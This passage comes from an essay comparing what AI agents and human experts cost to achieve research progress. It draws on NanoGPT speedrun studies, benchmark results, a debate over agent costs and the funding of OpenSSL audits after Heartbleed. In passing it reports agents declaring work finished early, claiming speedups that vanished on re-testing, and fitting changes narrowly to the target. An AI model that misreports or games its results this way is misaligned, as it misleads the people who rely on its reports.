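Earlier human work has no such effect in the model, because people remove low and high apples in equal proportion, but it leaves the agent fewer improvements to find. The equal proportion is a strong assumption, since people may well first find the improvements that are also easy for agents. If so, an agent's horizon would be shorter on a program that people had already worked on heavily.

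Cunningham and Shetty conclude that even if one agent is as good as one person, two agents may not be as good as two people. They give two different estimates of how much agents in March 2026 could improve leading algorithms. One is equivalent to about a week of professional labour, and the other, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, is equivalent to about a month.

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (August 2026) describes a case study that fits the predicted shape. The agent made very large gains with its first six hypotheses and small but frequent gains with the next seven. Few of the following 29 helped. The agent did not detect that it had run out of useful ideas, and it made further progress only after a person widened the range of changes it could try. This suggests that λ depends on an agent's tools and permissions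 as well as on the underlying model.

In their model, Cunningham and Shetty also treat human and AI work as separate and ignore the limited supply of computing power for experiments. They assume that finding one improvement doesn't help with finding the next, and that human discoveries don't bring new improvements within an agent's reach. In their view, a more capable AI model raises λ, so progress would come in jumps, with a new round of easy improvements after each release.

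### Where the measures fail

Lumpy progress makes every curve hard to measure. Someone working on a proof may have nothing to show for months and then finish it. Averaging many attempts would smooth the curve, but few studies can pay for many human attempts at the same long problem. Lumpy curves may also cross several times. An agent that briefly draws level with people at $8,500 has an expenditure horizon of $8,500, even if it trails them from $2,000 to $8,000.

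When the curves are nearly parallel, small errors in either one move the crossing point a long way. Suppose an agent starts 2 points ahead and then gains 9 points for every $10,000, while people gain 10. The curves cross at $20,000. If the agent actually gains 9.5 points, they cross at $40,000, and if it gains 10, they never cross. The result also depends on the assumed price of human work. In its NanoGPT study, METR found that assuming a human cost of $1,000 instead of $2,500 for each 1% speedup cut one agent's horizon from $3,300 to $120. METR's main defence is that the ranking of agents changes much less than the dollar figures do.

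Starting from a version of the problem that AI has already improved shortens the horizon, as the second run shows. An older version avoids this, but the model may have learned the later solutions in training. METR ran into both problems and had to look for a version that was neither too recent nor too old.

The expenditure horizon also has no finite value if an agent wins at every budget, which happens in the apple-picking model when λ = 1 and the agent's rate is higher than people's. If the agent's rate is 5 and people's is 1, people need exactly five times as much money to reach any given score. Jaffe and Sherburn found a real example in the four tasks for which they plotted scores against dollars. Opus 5.5 did better than the experts at lower cost on all four, and the curves did not cross within the budgets tested. They had also decided against using a time horizon, because their tasks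 have continuous scores with no natural pass mark and the method would have required human results at many levels of difficulty. When no horizon exists, METR also suggests describing the agent's progress without comparing it to people's, for example by the dollars it needs for each further 1% gain.

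## What should be counted in the cost of each side?

Many comparisons count only the cheapest part of the AI's work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on the same tasks from a range of occupations. People charged an average of $24.79 per task. The agents cost $0.94 or $2.39, depending on the model, a saving of 96% or 90%. The paper adds that a person may still need to check the agents' work. If checking each task took ten minutes at $50 an hour, it would cost $8.33, several times as much as the agent, and the 90% saving would fall to 57%.

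The cost of each side should include everything a buyer would have to pay to get a usable result from it. Neither cost should include money the buyer has already spent or would spend either way.

### The AI bill

Inference is the easiest cost to find because the provider invoices it. The inference cost should cover every run, including failed runs and those the operator stopped early. Free credits from a developer should count at the price another customer would pay.

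Experiments can cost more than inference, as they did in METR's NanoGPT runs, but an agent writing a proof may not need to run any. People who run experiments need the same chips as agents do, so both sides should pay the same price for them.

Engineering covers building the scaffolding and the test environment, and refining the instructions. It often goes unreported because the developer's own staff do it. An agent that anyone can download adds almost no engineering cost. But if an engineer spends two months on scaffolding for a single problem, that is a large human contribution to the result.

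Reviewing an AI system's work can shrink its cost advantage as sharply as it shrinks its speed advantage. In *GDPval*, the average task took $361 of an expert's time, 474 times the cost of a GPT-5 draft. But an expert's review of each draft cost another $86. If the expert reviewed one draft and did the task from scratch whenever the draft wasn't good enough, the average cost was about $307, only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do every task. Comparing costs without review also put OpenAI's models in the wrong order. GPT-4o ranked first because its drafts were 5,172 times cheaper than an expert's work, but so few were good enough that using it cost more than leaving the whole job to the expert.

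The comparison should also count the cost of mistakes that get past the reviewer. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams of developers and agents, and counts wages, tokens and the cost of bugs that reach users. The bugs cost more than the labour, though this result depends on the assumed price of a bug. Comparisons often omit the cost of missed mistakes. *GDPval* does, although experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic if used in real life. A 1% chance of a mistake that costs $36,000 adds $360 to the expected cost of a task, about as much as the expert's time. The human side should include this cost too, since experts also make expensive mistakes.

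Training is the hardest cost to assign. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), a mathematical model of when organisations replace staff with AI, separates the fixed cost of training a system from the marginal cost of running it. An outside customer should normally leave out the training cost, because the price per token already includes whatever part of it the developer is trying to recover. A developer deciding whether to train a model has to include it. If training costs $500 million and the model does 10 million jobs, training adds $50 to the cost of each job. If the developer trains a special version for one contest, the whole cost of training that version should be counted in that contest.

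### An invented bill

Suppose a company announces that its agent searched a widely used program for security flaws at a cost of $20,000. The agent produced 40 reports, and a specialist who charges $150 an hour needs three hours to check each one.

| Item | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | All runs, including failures | $20,000 |
| Engineering | Scaffolding and test environment | $10,000 |
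| Validation | 40 reports × 3 hours × $150 | $18,000 |
| Total | | $48,000 |

The total of $48,000 is 2.4 times the advertised $20,000. At $150 an hour, $20,000 would buy 133 hours of a human auditor's time and $48,000 would buy 320. A study that gave the auditors the advertised budget would therefore give them less than half the time they should have.

The announcement might also give a cost of $500 per report. If only 12 of the 40 reports describe real flaws, each real flaw cost $4,000. Checking the 28 false reports cost $12,600, so filtering out most of them before a person saw them could save more than a large cut in token prices.

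### Why the successful run is the wrong price

Suppose the $20,000 of inference paid for 400 runs at $50 each, and one of them found the most serious flaw. That run cost $50, but nobody could have bought it alone, because nobody knew beforehand which of the 400 would succeed. The $50 figure is useful only to someone who already knows where to look, such as an attacker who has read the repair and wants to reconstruct the flaw.

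The same mistake is possible with people. If ten auditors each spend a week on a program and one notices the flaw on Tuesday afternoon, finding it cost ten weeks' pay, not an afternoon's.

The average cost, which is the total divided by the number of results, can also mislead because it can differ from the marginal cost, which is what the next result would add to the total. In the example, the company could reuse the scaffolding to search a second, similar program, so the second search would add $38,000. Over ten programs, the engineering comes to $1,000 each and the average search costs $39,000. The agent's cost to compare with people's is $38,000 for a buyer who already has the scaffolding and $48,000 for one who would build it for a single search.

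Within a single search, flaws usually cost more to find as the easier ones run out. An agent can therefore have a lower average cost per flaw than an auditor even when the next $10,000 would be better spent on the auditor.

### The human bill

The rate of $150 an hour in these examples matches a salary of $300,000 spread over 2,000 hours. An employer pays more than that for an hour of useful work. If benefits, taxes and equipment add 30%, the yearly cost is $390,000. If leave, training and meetings also take up 500 of the 2,000 hours, the employer pays $260 for each hour spent on the project, and $48,000 buys about 185 hours instead of 320. A consultancy's rate also has to cover management, time between clients and profit.

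The right figure for expert time depends on the buyer. A company that would have to hire a consultancy should use the billed rate. One that already employs the experts should use the value of the work they would otherwise be doing, which may be close to nothing in a quiet month and far above their wages just before a product launch.

*GDPval* prices its experts, who had an average of 14 years' experience, at the median wage for their occupation, and acknowledges that this probably understates their cost. Doubling the wage would double the cost ratio without review, from 474 to 948. It would hardly change the ratio with review, which is 1.18, because expert time makes up nearly all the cost on both sides once someone has to review the drafts.

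The cost of the human side should also include review. *GDPval* assumes that the expert's work is acceptable without review, although a supervisor would often check it. If that review also cost $86, GPT-5's advantage would rise from 1.18 to about 1.24.

Dead ends are the human equivalent of failed runs. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun said in interviews that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and labour estimates based on finished work can easily miss those hours.

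Recruiting people costs more as tasks get longer. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, METR's David Rein explains that longer tasks require people with more specialised expertise, who charge more and fail more often. Using a single hourly rate for every task therefore understates the human cost of long ones. Rein also estimates that measuring people's times on METR's main set of tasks cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is a cost of running the study and should not be counted for either side.

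Both sides also draw on knowledge that someone else has paid for. An expert recovers the cost of education through higher fees, much as a developer recovers training costs through token prices. Published research is free to both. But knowledge of a particular project may need to be counted separately. If the baseline uses an auditor who has worked on the program for ten years, a buyer who would have to hire a newcomer should add the cost of the weeks the newcomer needs to learn the code. If staff wrote a guide to the program for the agent, the AI's cost should include their time.

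### Do agents become less competitive as tasks get longer?

An agent that costs very little on a one-hour task may cost more than a person on a one-week task. If agents generally become more expensive relative to people as tasks lengthen, extrapolating the trend in time horizons gives too early a date for AI to replace paid work, because when agents can first do the longer tasks, few employers would pay what they cost.

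In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord argued that the costs of AI agents may be rising exponentially. He based this on a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches against its budget per task. The human line is nearly straight because an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job, at a rate of about $120 an hour. The models' lines rise steeply at first and then flatten. Ord calculated a model's hourly cost at a given point on its line by dividing the budget by the time horizon.

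| Model | Point on its line | Hourly cost by Ord's method |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where its line levels off | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

By this reckoning, o3 would cost $525 on a task an engineer could do for $180, and would fail half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. Ord warned that the sample was small. He also warned that METR had estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of o1, an older model, so the true costs might be several times lower.

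A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong used METR's records of individual runs instead. For each model, it took the solved tasks whose length was close to the model's time horizon and divided the inference cost of each by what a person would have cost. The typical ratio was about 3% for current leading models, and the ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The two methods differ because most tasks use much less than the per-task budget limit. The time horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of every length, so success on very long tasks raises it. Suppose an agent solves two-hour tasks for $2 each and a few four-hour tasks for $10 each. Raising the limit from $2 to $10 lets it finish those four-hour tasks, which lifts its horizon from 1.5 hours to two. Ord's method divides $10 by two hours and gets $5 an hour, but the agent still spends only $2 on a two-hour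 task, or $1 an hour.

In the reply's data, GPT-5 typically used $1.29 of tokens when it solved a task of one to two hours, but its horizon reached that range only when the spending limit was above $10. The reply estimates that Ord's method overstates typical hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model. Because the error varies so much between models, it makes the trend unreliable as well as the individual figures. The reply is right on this point, because a buyer pays for the tokens an agent uses, not for the limit.

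The reply's figure of 3% has its own selection problem. At its time horizon a model fails half the tasks, and these may well be the ones that would have cost the most to solve. A model that solved only the cheap half would show a low cost ratio however expensive the other half was. The reply acknowledges this and repeats the calculation with failed runs included. That raises the ratio for some of OpenAI's older reasoning models, whose failed runs were expensive, but barely changes it for most other models. The reply also checks the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, where the ratios remain well below 1. These checks help, but the money spent on a failed run doesn't show what success would have cost, and the 80% check covers shorter tasks.

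A further test in the reply is less affected by the problem. It counts a task as a success only if the model solves it for less than a set fraction of the human cost. Horizons still doubled about every three months, even when that fraction was one thirty-second. If progress had come mainly from spending more relative to the human cost, such a tight limit should have slowed it considerably.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes the same side of the dispute, arguing that a rising cost per task is not enough to show that agents are becoming less cost-competitive with people, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. An agent that spends $1 on a one-hour task and $8 on an eight-hour task has the same cost relative to human labor on both.

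Ord had softened the claim before the reply appeared. In forum comments collected as *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord describes the result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend". Ord also accepts an objection from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that METR's lines show what an agent has achieved when its run is cut short. An agent that knew it had a small budget might have achieved more. Ord commented on a draft of the LessWrong reply but does not appear to have answered it publicly.

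Ord makes a related argument that newer training methods improve models mainly by getting them to use more tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. On that view, a model that is too expensive for a task when it first succeeds will not stay so for long.

The evidence therefore favours the reply for software tasks up to about the length of a model's time horizon. Well beyond the horizon, costs can still rise steeply because of failures. In a simple model that Ord had proposed earlier, an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every stretch of work, so its success rate halves with each additional horizon's worth of length. If every attempt costs 3% of the human price, then on a task *n* times as long as the horizon:

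cost ratio per success = 0.03 × 2ⁿ

This gives 6% at the horizon and 96% at five times the horizon, where the agent needs 32 attempts on average. Ord now thinks the model probably underestimates success on long tasks, because later analysis by Gus Hamilton suggests that the risk of a fatal error declines as a task goes on.

The formula also leaves out the cost of checking whether each attempt succeeded. Take a two-hour task at the agent's horizon, which an engineer would do for $240. Inference at 3% of that price costs $7.20 per attempt, and if the engineer needs 20 minutes to check the result, that costs another $40. Half the attempts fail, so each success costs about $94, or 39% of the human price. Halving the checking time would save the buyer $40 per success, compared with about $7 from halving the price of tokens.

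## Who achieves more in AI research for the same money?

In 2024, METR released RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, and the results of 71 attempts by 61 human experts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task, but the experts scored twice as high as the best agents when both had 32 hours.

RE-Bench's experts worked for eight hours at a time, so its 32-hour human result is the best of four separate attempts, each by a different person. One person with four eight-hour days might do better by building on early results, or worse by running out of ideas.

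Both sides had the same number of hours. Matching their budgets instead would help the agent most when experiments are cheap. Suppose an expert costs $150 an hour, an agent uses $10 of tokens an hour, and each needs one chip at $2.50 an hour. The expert's 32 hours would cost $4,880, which would pay for about 390 hours of the agent's work. If the experiments needed 32 chips at a time, the expert's 32 hours would cost $7,360, which would pay for only about 82 hours of the agent's work.

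OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests the ability to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The best of three attempts by people with machine-learning PhDs scored about twice as high as the best agent, but the people had four times as long and also cost more. Giving them more time may have been reasonable then, because the strongest models stopped improving after a few hours. It would be harder to defend for models that can use the extra time.

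### Do benchmarks give AI too little to spend?

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), Joel Becker of METR argues that many benchmarks understate AI's capability because they let it do too little work. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, a person would probably need a few hours per problem, at a cost of hundreds of dollars, while agents spend at most a few dollars. If each doubling of spending added 5 points to an agent's score, raising its budget from $3 to $300 would add about 33 points.

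RE-Bench gives the argument some support. METR's staff expected the agents' scores to level off with more attempts, but the scores kept rising. The experts still led at 32 hours because their scores rose faster. The agents' continued gains depend on RE-Bench letting them see their scores as they work. A single long attempt usually levels off, but a simple program can use those scores to run many short attempts and keep the best. On tasks without such a score, someone has to be paid to choose the best attempt.

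Becker acknowledges that METR does not know where the gains from extra tokens end. Extra tokens should help with large software projects that can be split into parts, and with experiments that benefit from trying many cheap options. For other kinds of work, the benefit of bigger budgets is still mostly a prediction.

Agents also often stop before using their whole budget. On PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours to improve a language model on one chip, several models stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that each used less than half of their token budget. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. An evaluator can prompt such an agent to continue, but more time does not guarantee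 new ideas. One agent tried and rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then kept the same approach for the remaining 110 hours.

Extra spending can also make an ordinary method look better than it is. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites a study of web agents in which adding memory and skill modules rarely improved on a plain agent with the same number of tokens. Becker's argument is therefore a good reason to give agents more money, but their scores still have to come from actual runs at the higher budget.

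### What METR measured on NanoGPT

METR's July 2026 NanoGPT study ran agents at high budgets and priced both human and agent work in dollars. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors edit the code that trains a small language model to try to make it reach a fixed prediction error in less time on the same eight chips. Each accepted improvement sets a new record, and the next contributor starts from that code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

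METR first estimated what people would charge for the next improvement. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records and asked them about six in detail. They estimated that those six took 142 hours of work, for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code and discussion behind each record and estimate the hours. The model's average was about 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates were too low for the six records that the contributors described. METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

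METR used the interviews to correct the model, so the agreement between 14 and 16 hours is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The interviews and the model often differed on individual records. The model estimated about 7 hours for one record because the final code change was small, but the contributor reported 40 hours of reading and experiments.

METR then ran six models on their own, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 on tokens and experiments over five days, with access to 32 chips. The software prompted the agents to continue, because they often reported being finished after little work.

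Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that only appear to help. METR repeated every apparent improvement at least 40 times. All the progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while Claude Opus 4.8 kept a speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At $2,500 per 1%, people would have achieved a 4% speedup for the same $10,000. The agents lost their advantage at much smaller budgets. Their expenditure horizon (the largest equal budget at which they still match people) was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

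METR also asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes they would accept. The maintainer would have accepted about 70%, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". Some changes were fitted so closely to the target that they would be useless elsewhere. For example, one stopped training part of the model once the model had almost reached the target.

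This review matters for the comparison because the human rate comes from accepted records. If only 60% of Opus 4.8's 1.5% speedup counts, its useful speedup is 0.9%. People would deliver that for about $2,250, so Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon can't be higher than that amount.

### How the price of human work changes the answer

METR repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher price for human work. At the expenditure horizon, people and the agent achieve the same speedup, so dividing the horizon by the human price gives the agent's speedup at that point.

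| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Opus 4.8's horizon | Its speedup by then | GPT-5.5's horizon | Its speedup by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If people cost $1,000 per 1% gained, Opus 4.8 falls behind after $120 and never catches up, since people would have gained 3.3% by $3,300. If they cost $2,500 per 1%, the same run stays level or ahead until $3,300. Above $2,500, the horizon grows roughly in proportion to the price of people's gains, because Opus 4.8 has almost stopped finding improvements. The $14,400 horizon is more than METR spent on the run, so it assumes that Opus 4.8 would have found no further improvements with a few thousand dollars more.

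The ranking of the two models isn't entirely safe either. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead in the first row and well behind in the others.

Whether people or Opus 4.8 would achieve more for $10,000 depends on which row is used. People would deliver a speedup of 10%, 4% or 1%, while Opus 4.8 would deliver roughly 1.5% in all three cases.

The contributors' own records cover most of this range. One took 5 hours and gave a 1.3% speedup, or about $580 per 1%. Another took 16 hours and gave 0.3%, or $8,000 per 1%. A sponsor who pays for one attempt could get either result. An average over many records is a better guide, but it rests on detailed accounts of only six records.

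The costs that METR left out would mostly raise the human price. One contributor estimated spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, on top of the time spent on particular records. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. If others did as much, the price would roughly double to $5,000 per 1%, and Opus 4.8's horizon would be about $7,000. METR also left out the cost of producing the research papers that inspired some records, though agents can read those papers for free too. Chips for the human contributors cost a few hundred dollars per record, which makes little difference.

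The right price also depends on whom the sponsor can hire. The same contributor spent about 70 hours on their first record, mostly learning the code and the rules, and about ten minutes on their latest. A sponsor who already knows several prolific contributors should use a much lower price than one who has to train a newcomer.

METR concluded that agents working alone had so far contributed little to progress on the NanoGPT speedrun. That conclusion is more secure than any single horizon, because even the most favourable horizon in the table is under 6% of the human effort, which METR estimated at about 1,650 hours, worth about $250,000. Similar questions now arise before a model's release. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 to judge whether using it would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, one of the five tasks was a restricted version of the speedrun.

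### Why agents do better on fresh problems

Jaffe and Sherburn obtained a much better result for AI in October 2026. They wanted to measure skill at choosing and interpreting experiments separately from programming skill. In *TasteVal*, an expert or an AI model describes each experiment in words, and a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and reports the results. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

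Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage over the best experts is measured in chip time, so it is not cost-matched. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37), mainly because results differ greatly between tasks. The next best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, were also ahead on average, but their intervals include a tie.

An average expert run cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour, while an Opus 5.5 run cost $282, so the money for one expert run would buy 32 Opus runs. The gap is larger than that because the human baseline is the best attempt on each task. Experts made 24 attempts on eight tasks, an average of three per task, which cost about $27,400 per task. That would buy 97 runs of Opus 5.5, whose score is the average of its runs rather than its best.

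Nobody knows how much 97 runs would add. Jaffe and Sherburn did make an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments. Its total cost rose by 53%, and the chip time it needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 1.38. The confidence interval for that factor is 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference to chip time.

Unlike the NanoGPT result, this one hardly depends on what people cost. Opus 5.5 would still have been much cheaper if the experts had worked for a tenth of their pay.

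The newer model explains only part of the contrast with NanoGPT, because Opus 4.8 fell behind people at $3,300 in METR's study but came close to the best experts on *TasteVal*, with 0.84 times their efficiency. The starting points were also very different. *TasteVal* starts from a deliberately weak solution to a new problem, and the typical expert worked on it for 67 hours. METR's agents started from a program on which people had already spent more than a thousand hours. Early in the speedrun, people also made quick progress by applying known techniques, at about $200 per 1% improvement. Agents seem strongest at this early stage, perhaps because people find the easiest improvements first, which leaves fewer that agents can find later. The apple-picking model does not predict this because it assumes people find easy and hard improvements in equal proportion.

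The kinds of ideas that people and agents tried fit this explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 final solutions by AI systems. None contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the experts' solutions. But METR classified a third of the speedrun records set between January 2025 and March 2026 as inventions, which took about eight times as many hours per 1% as techniques copied from elsewhere. If people's advantage lies in original ideas, a study that gives each expert 40 chip hours is unlikely to detect it.

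The tasks also suit agents because scoring is quick and reliable, whereas in real research people often have to work out what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts never faced the harder version, so their scores might have fallen too. The strongest experts also measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Such checks would be valuable on NanoGPT, where METR found that some agents had made no real progress.

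To learn whether people would eventually overtake Opus 5.5, researchers would have to pay experts for much longer attempts. The title of an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### Newer models on the speedrun

Newer agents have gone further on a different track of the NanoGPT contest, which counts training steps instead of time. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the computing company's two-week trial in May. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the human baseline. The two agents in the trial used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Even at $2.50 an hour, the chip time would cost $35,000, excluding tokens, which is enough to pay an expert for 233 hours. The company used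 idle chips, so its own cost was lower, but another buyer would have to pay for them. The trial shows that agents could beat the record, but not that they did so more cheaply than people could.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* later compared 18 models, starting from 3,290 steps, with a human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap, while Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. These models are only months apart, so METR's horizons for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are probably a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

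Fable 5 still shows diminishing returns. It closed about 41% of the gap in its first day and needed almost eight more days to close another 41%. Prime Intellect lets readers compare the models at equal hours, experiments or tokens, but doesn't report what the human record cost. Readers therefore can't tell whether people would have made more progress with the money spent on those extra days.

None of these speedrun trials tests a person and an agent working together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a program that adapts a trained model to a new task. Each person had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540, so Fable 5 saved money overall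 if it added less than that to the cost of tokens and experiments. The pilot had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model improved on people working alone.

### Choosing what to work on

All these studies gave people and agents a problem to solve. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth solving, and the evidence on that favours people. *IdeaTaste* (2026) collected more than 90,000 research proposals from six models and compared them with the papers that human researchers later published. The models matched the ideas in those papers at only 18% of the human level. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the low match wasn't due to the models finding good ideas that people had missed.

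Models are also weaker than people at judging proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. These figures measure agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which projects will succeed.

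Neither study matched costs. AI proposals are far cheaper than human ones, but the saving is relatively small if the research itself is expensive. Suppose an expert's proposal takes $6,000 of working time, an AI proposal costs almost nothing, and carrying out either one costs $50,000. If one in five of the expert's projects succeeds and one in ten of the AI's does, each success costs $280,000 with the expert and $500,000 with the AI. The AI would cost less per success only if its success rate rose above about 18%, or if someone could pick out its good proposals cheaply.

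## What have human security audits cost and found since Heartbleed?

METR had to rely on interviews to estimate what human progress on the NanoGPT speedrun cost. Records are better for security audits, because several funders of open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) publish what they paid and what the auditors found. Much of this funding began after Heartbleed, a flaw that became public on April 7, 2014.

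Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a code library that websites and other programs use to encrypt their traffic. It let attackers read a server's memory, including the private keys that protect its connections. The Register (2016) cites some estimates that two thirds of web servers used OpenSSL. Released versions had contained the bug for two years.

MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014) reports that OpenSSL had 11 developers, most of them volunteers, and that its foundation had only one full-time employee. The foundation had received $2,000 in donations the year before. ACM Queue estimated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time a year, for more than half a million lines of code. The foundation also earned money from consulting and support, though never more than $1 million a year, and its staff had to spend time on what those clients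 wanted. The two years Heartbleed went undetected in public code are therefore weak evidence about what well-paid auditors would have missed.

### From emergency donations to support contracts

Later that April, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) to pay for neglected software. Each backer pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. Reports of the total differ because companies kept joining. CRN counted twelve companies and $3.6 million in *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants*. Ars Technica also counted Qualcomm, for a total of $3.9 million. Five more companies joined in May, bringing the total to eighteen companies and $5.4 million, the figure in eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* (2014). By February 2015, the total was about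 $5.5 million, according to Kerner (2015).

OpenSSL shared this money with other projects. OpenSSL says that CII paid two people to work on the library full time for three years and also paid for a security audit. The Linux Foundation's director, Jim Zemlin, told eWeek that the foundation did not disclose sums for individual projects, so outsiders cannot calculate that audit's cost per flaw. The two developers together worked for about 312 weeks, while a later audit of OpenSSL took eight or nine. A security budget can pay for maintenance as well as searches for flaws, and a cost-matched baseline should allow for both.

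OpenSSL always regarded CII's money as a short-term measure. Since 2020 its income has come mainly from support contracts, which companies buy for technical help or fixes for old versions. The OpenSSL Corporation (2026), its commercial arm, now has 21 staff. It received all its 2025 revenue from such contracts and roughly broke even. A separate OpenSSL Foundation (2024) still takes sponsorship from companies such as Bloomberg and Microsoft. For open-source security more widely, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in March from seven AI and technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That is more than twice what CII had raised.

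### What the OpenSSL audits found

The Open Crypto Audit Project, a nonprofit research group, organised the 2015 audit that CII paid for. White (2016), in *The OpenSSL 1.1 Audit*, summed up its constraints as "Schedule, funding, or quality: Pick 2". The auditors concentrated on the most widely used functions and gave low priority to others, including the code for AES, a standard cipher. They read code by hand and used fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of malformed inputs and watches for crashes. One 228-hour fuzzing run tried more than 28 million inputs on the code that reads website certificates without causing a crash.

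In the second phase, the auditors found more, including two errors that might have let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. OpenSSL (2016) nevertheless concluded that the audit had found no flaw of moderate or higher severity in any released version. This was partly because the auditors had examined a version still in development. Errors that developers fix before release never endanger users, but counts of flaws in released software leave them out. OpenSSL also made fuzzing a regular part of its development, as the auditors had recommended, and this may have been more useful than any single finding.

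Later audits were narrower. For *Audit of OpenSSL's randomness generation*, Aumasson and Vennard (2018) spent about 18 hours reviewing roughly 3,000 lines of code, and warned that they had probably missed bugs. Two engineers from the security firm Quarkslab spent a combined 60 working days auditing OpenSSL 1.1.1 (Quarkslab, 2019).

Only the 2023 audit has a public price. Alpha-Omega, a fund that Microsoft, Google and Amazon support, paid $127,968 for it, according to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Alpha-Omega's *Grant Recipients* lists the job as eight engineer-weeks by the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenSSL (2024) reports 24 findings, four of medium severity, six low and the rest informational. None was serious enough to receive a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *OpenSSL* (2023) instead gives nine weeks and 23 findings. AI systems have since found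 flaws in OpenSSL that did receive CVEs, so the audit did not show that the code was free of such flaws.

The price is about $400 an hour for eight 40-hour weeks, or $355 for nine, and may include the cost of organising the audit. At the $150 an hour used in earlier examples, eight weeks would have cost $48,000. A study that prices auditors at $150 could therefore give the human side more than twice as many hours as a real buyer would get for the same money.

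At that price, nobody has come close to paying for a thorough reading of the whole library. Auditors working at Aumasson and Vennard's pace would need 3,000 hours to cover half a million lines, which would cost $1.2 million at $400 an hour.

### A price list for audits

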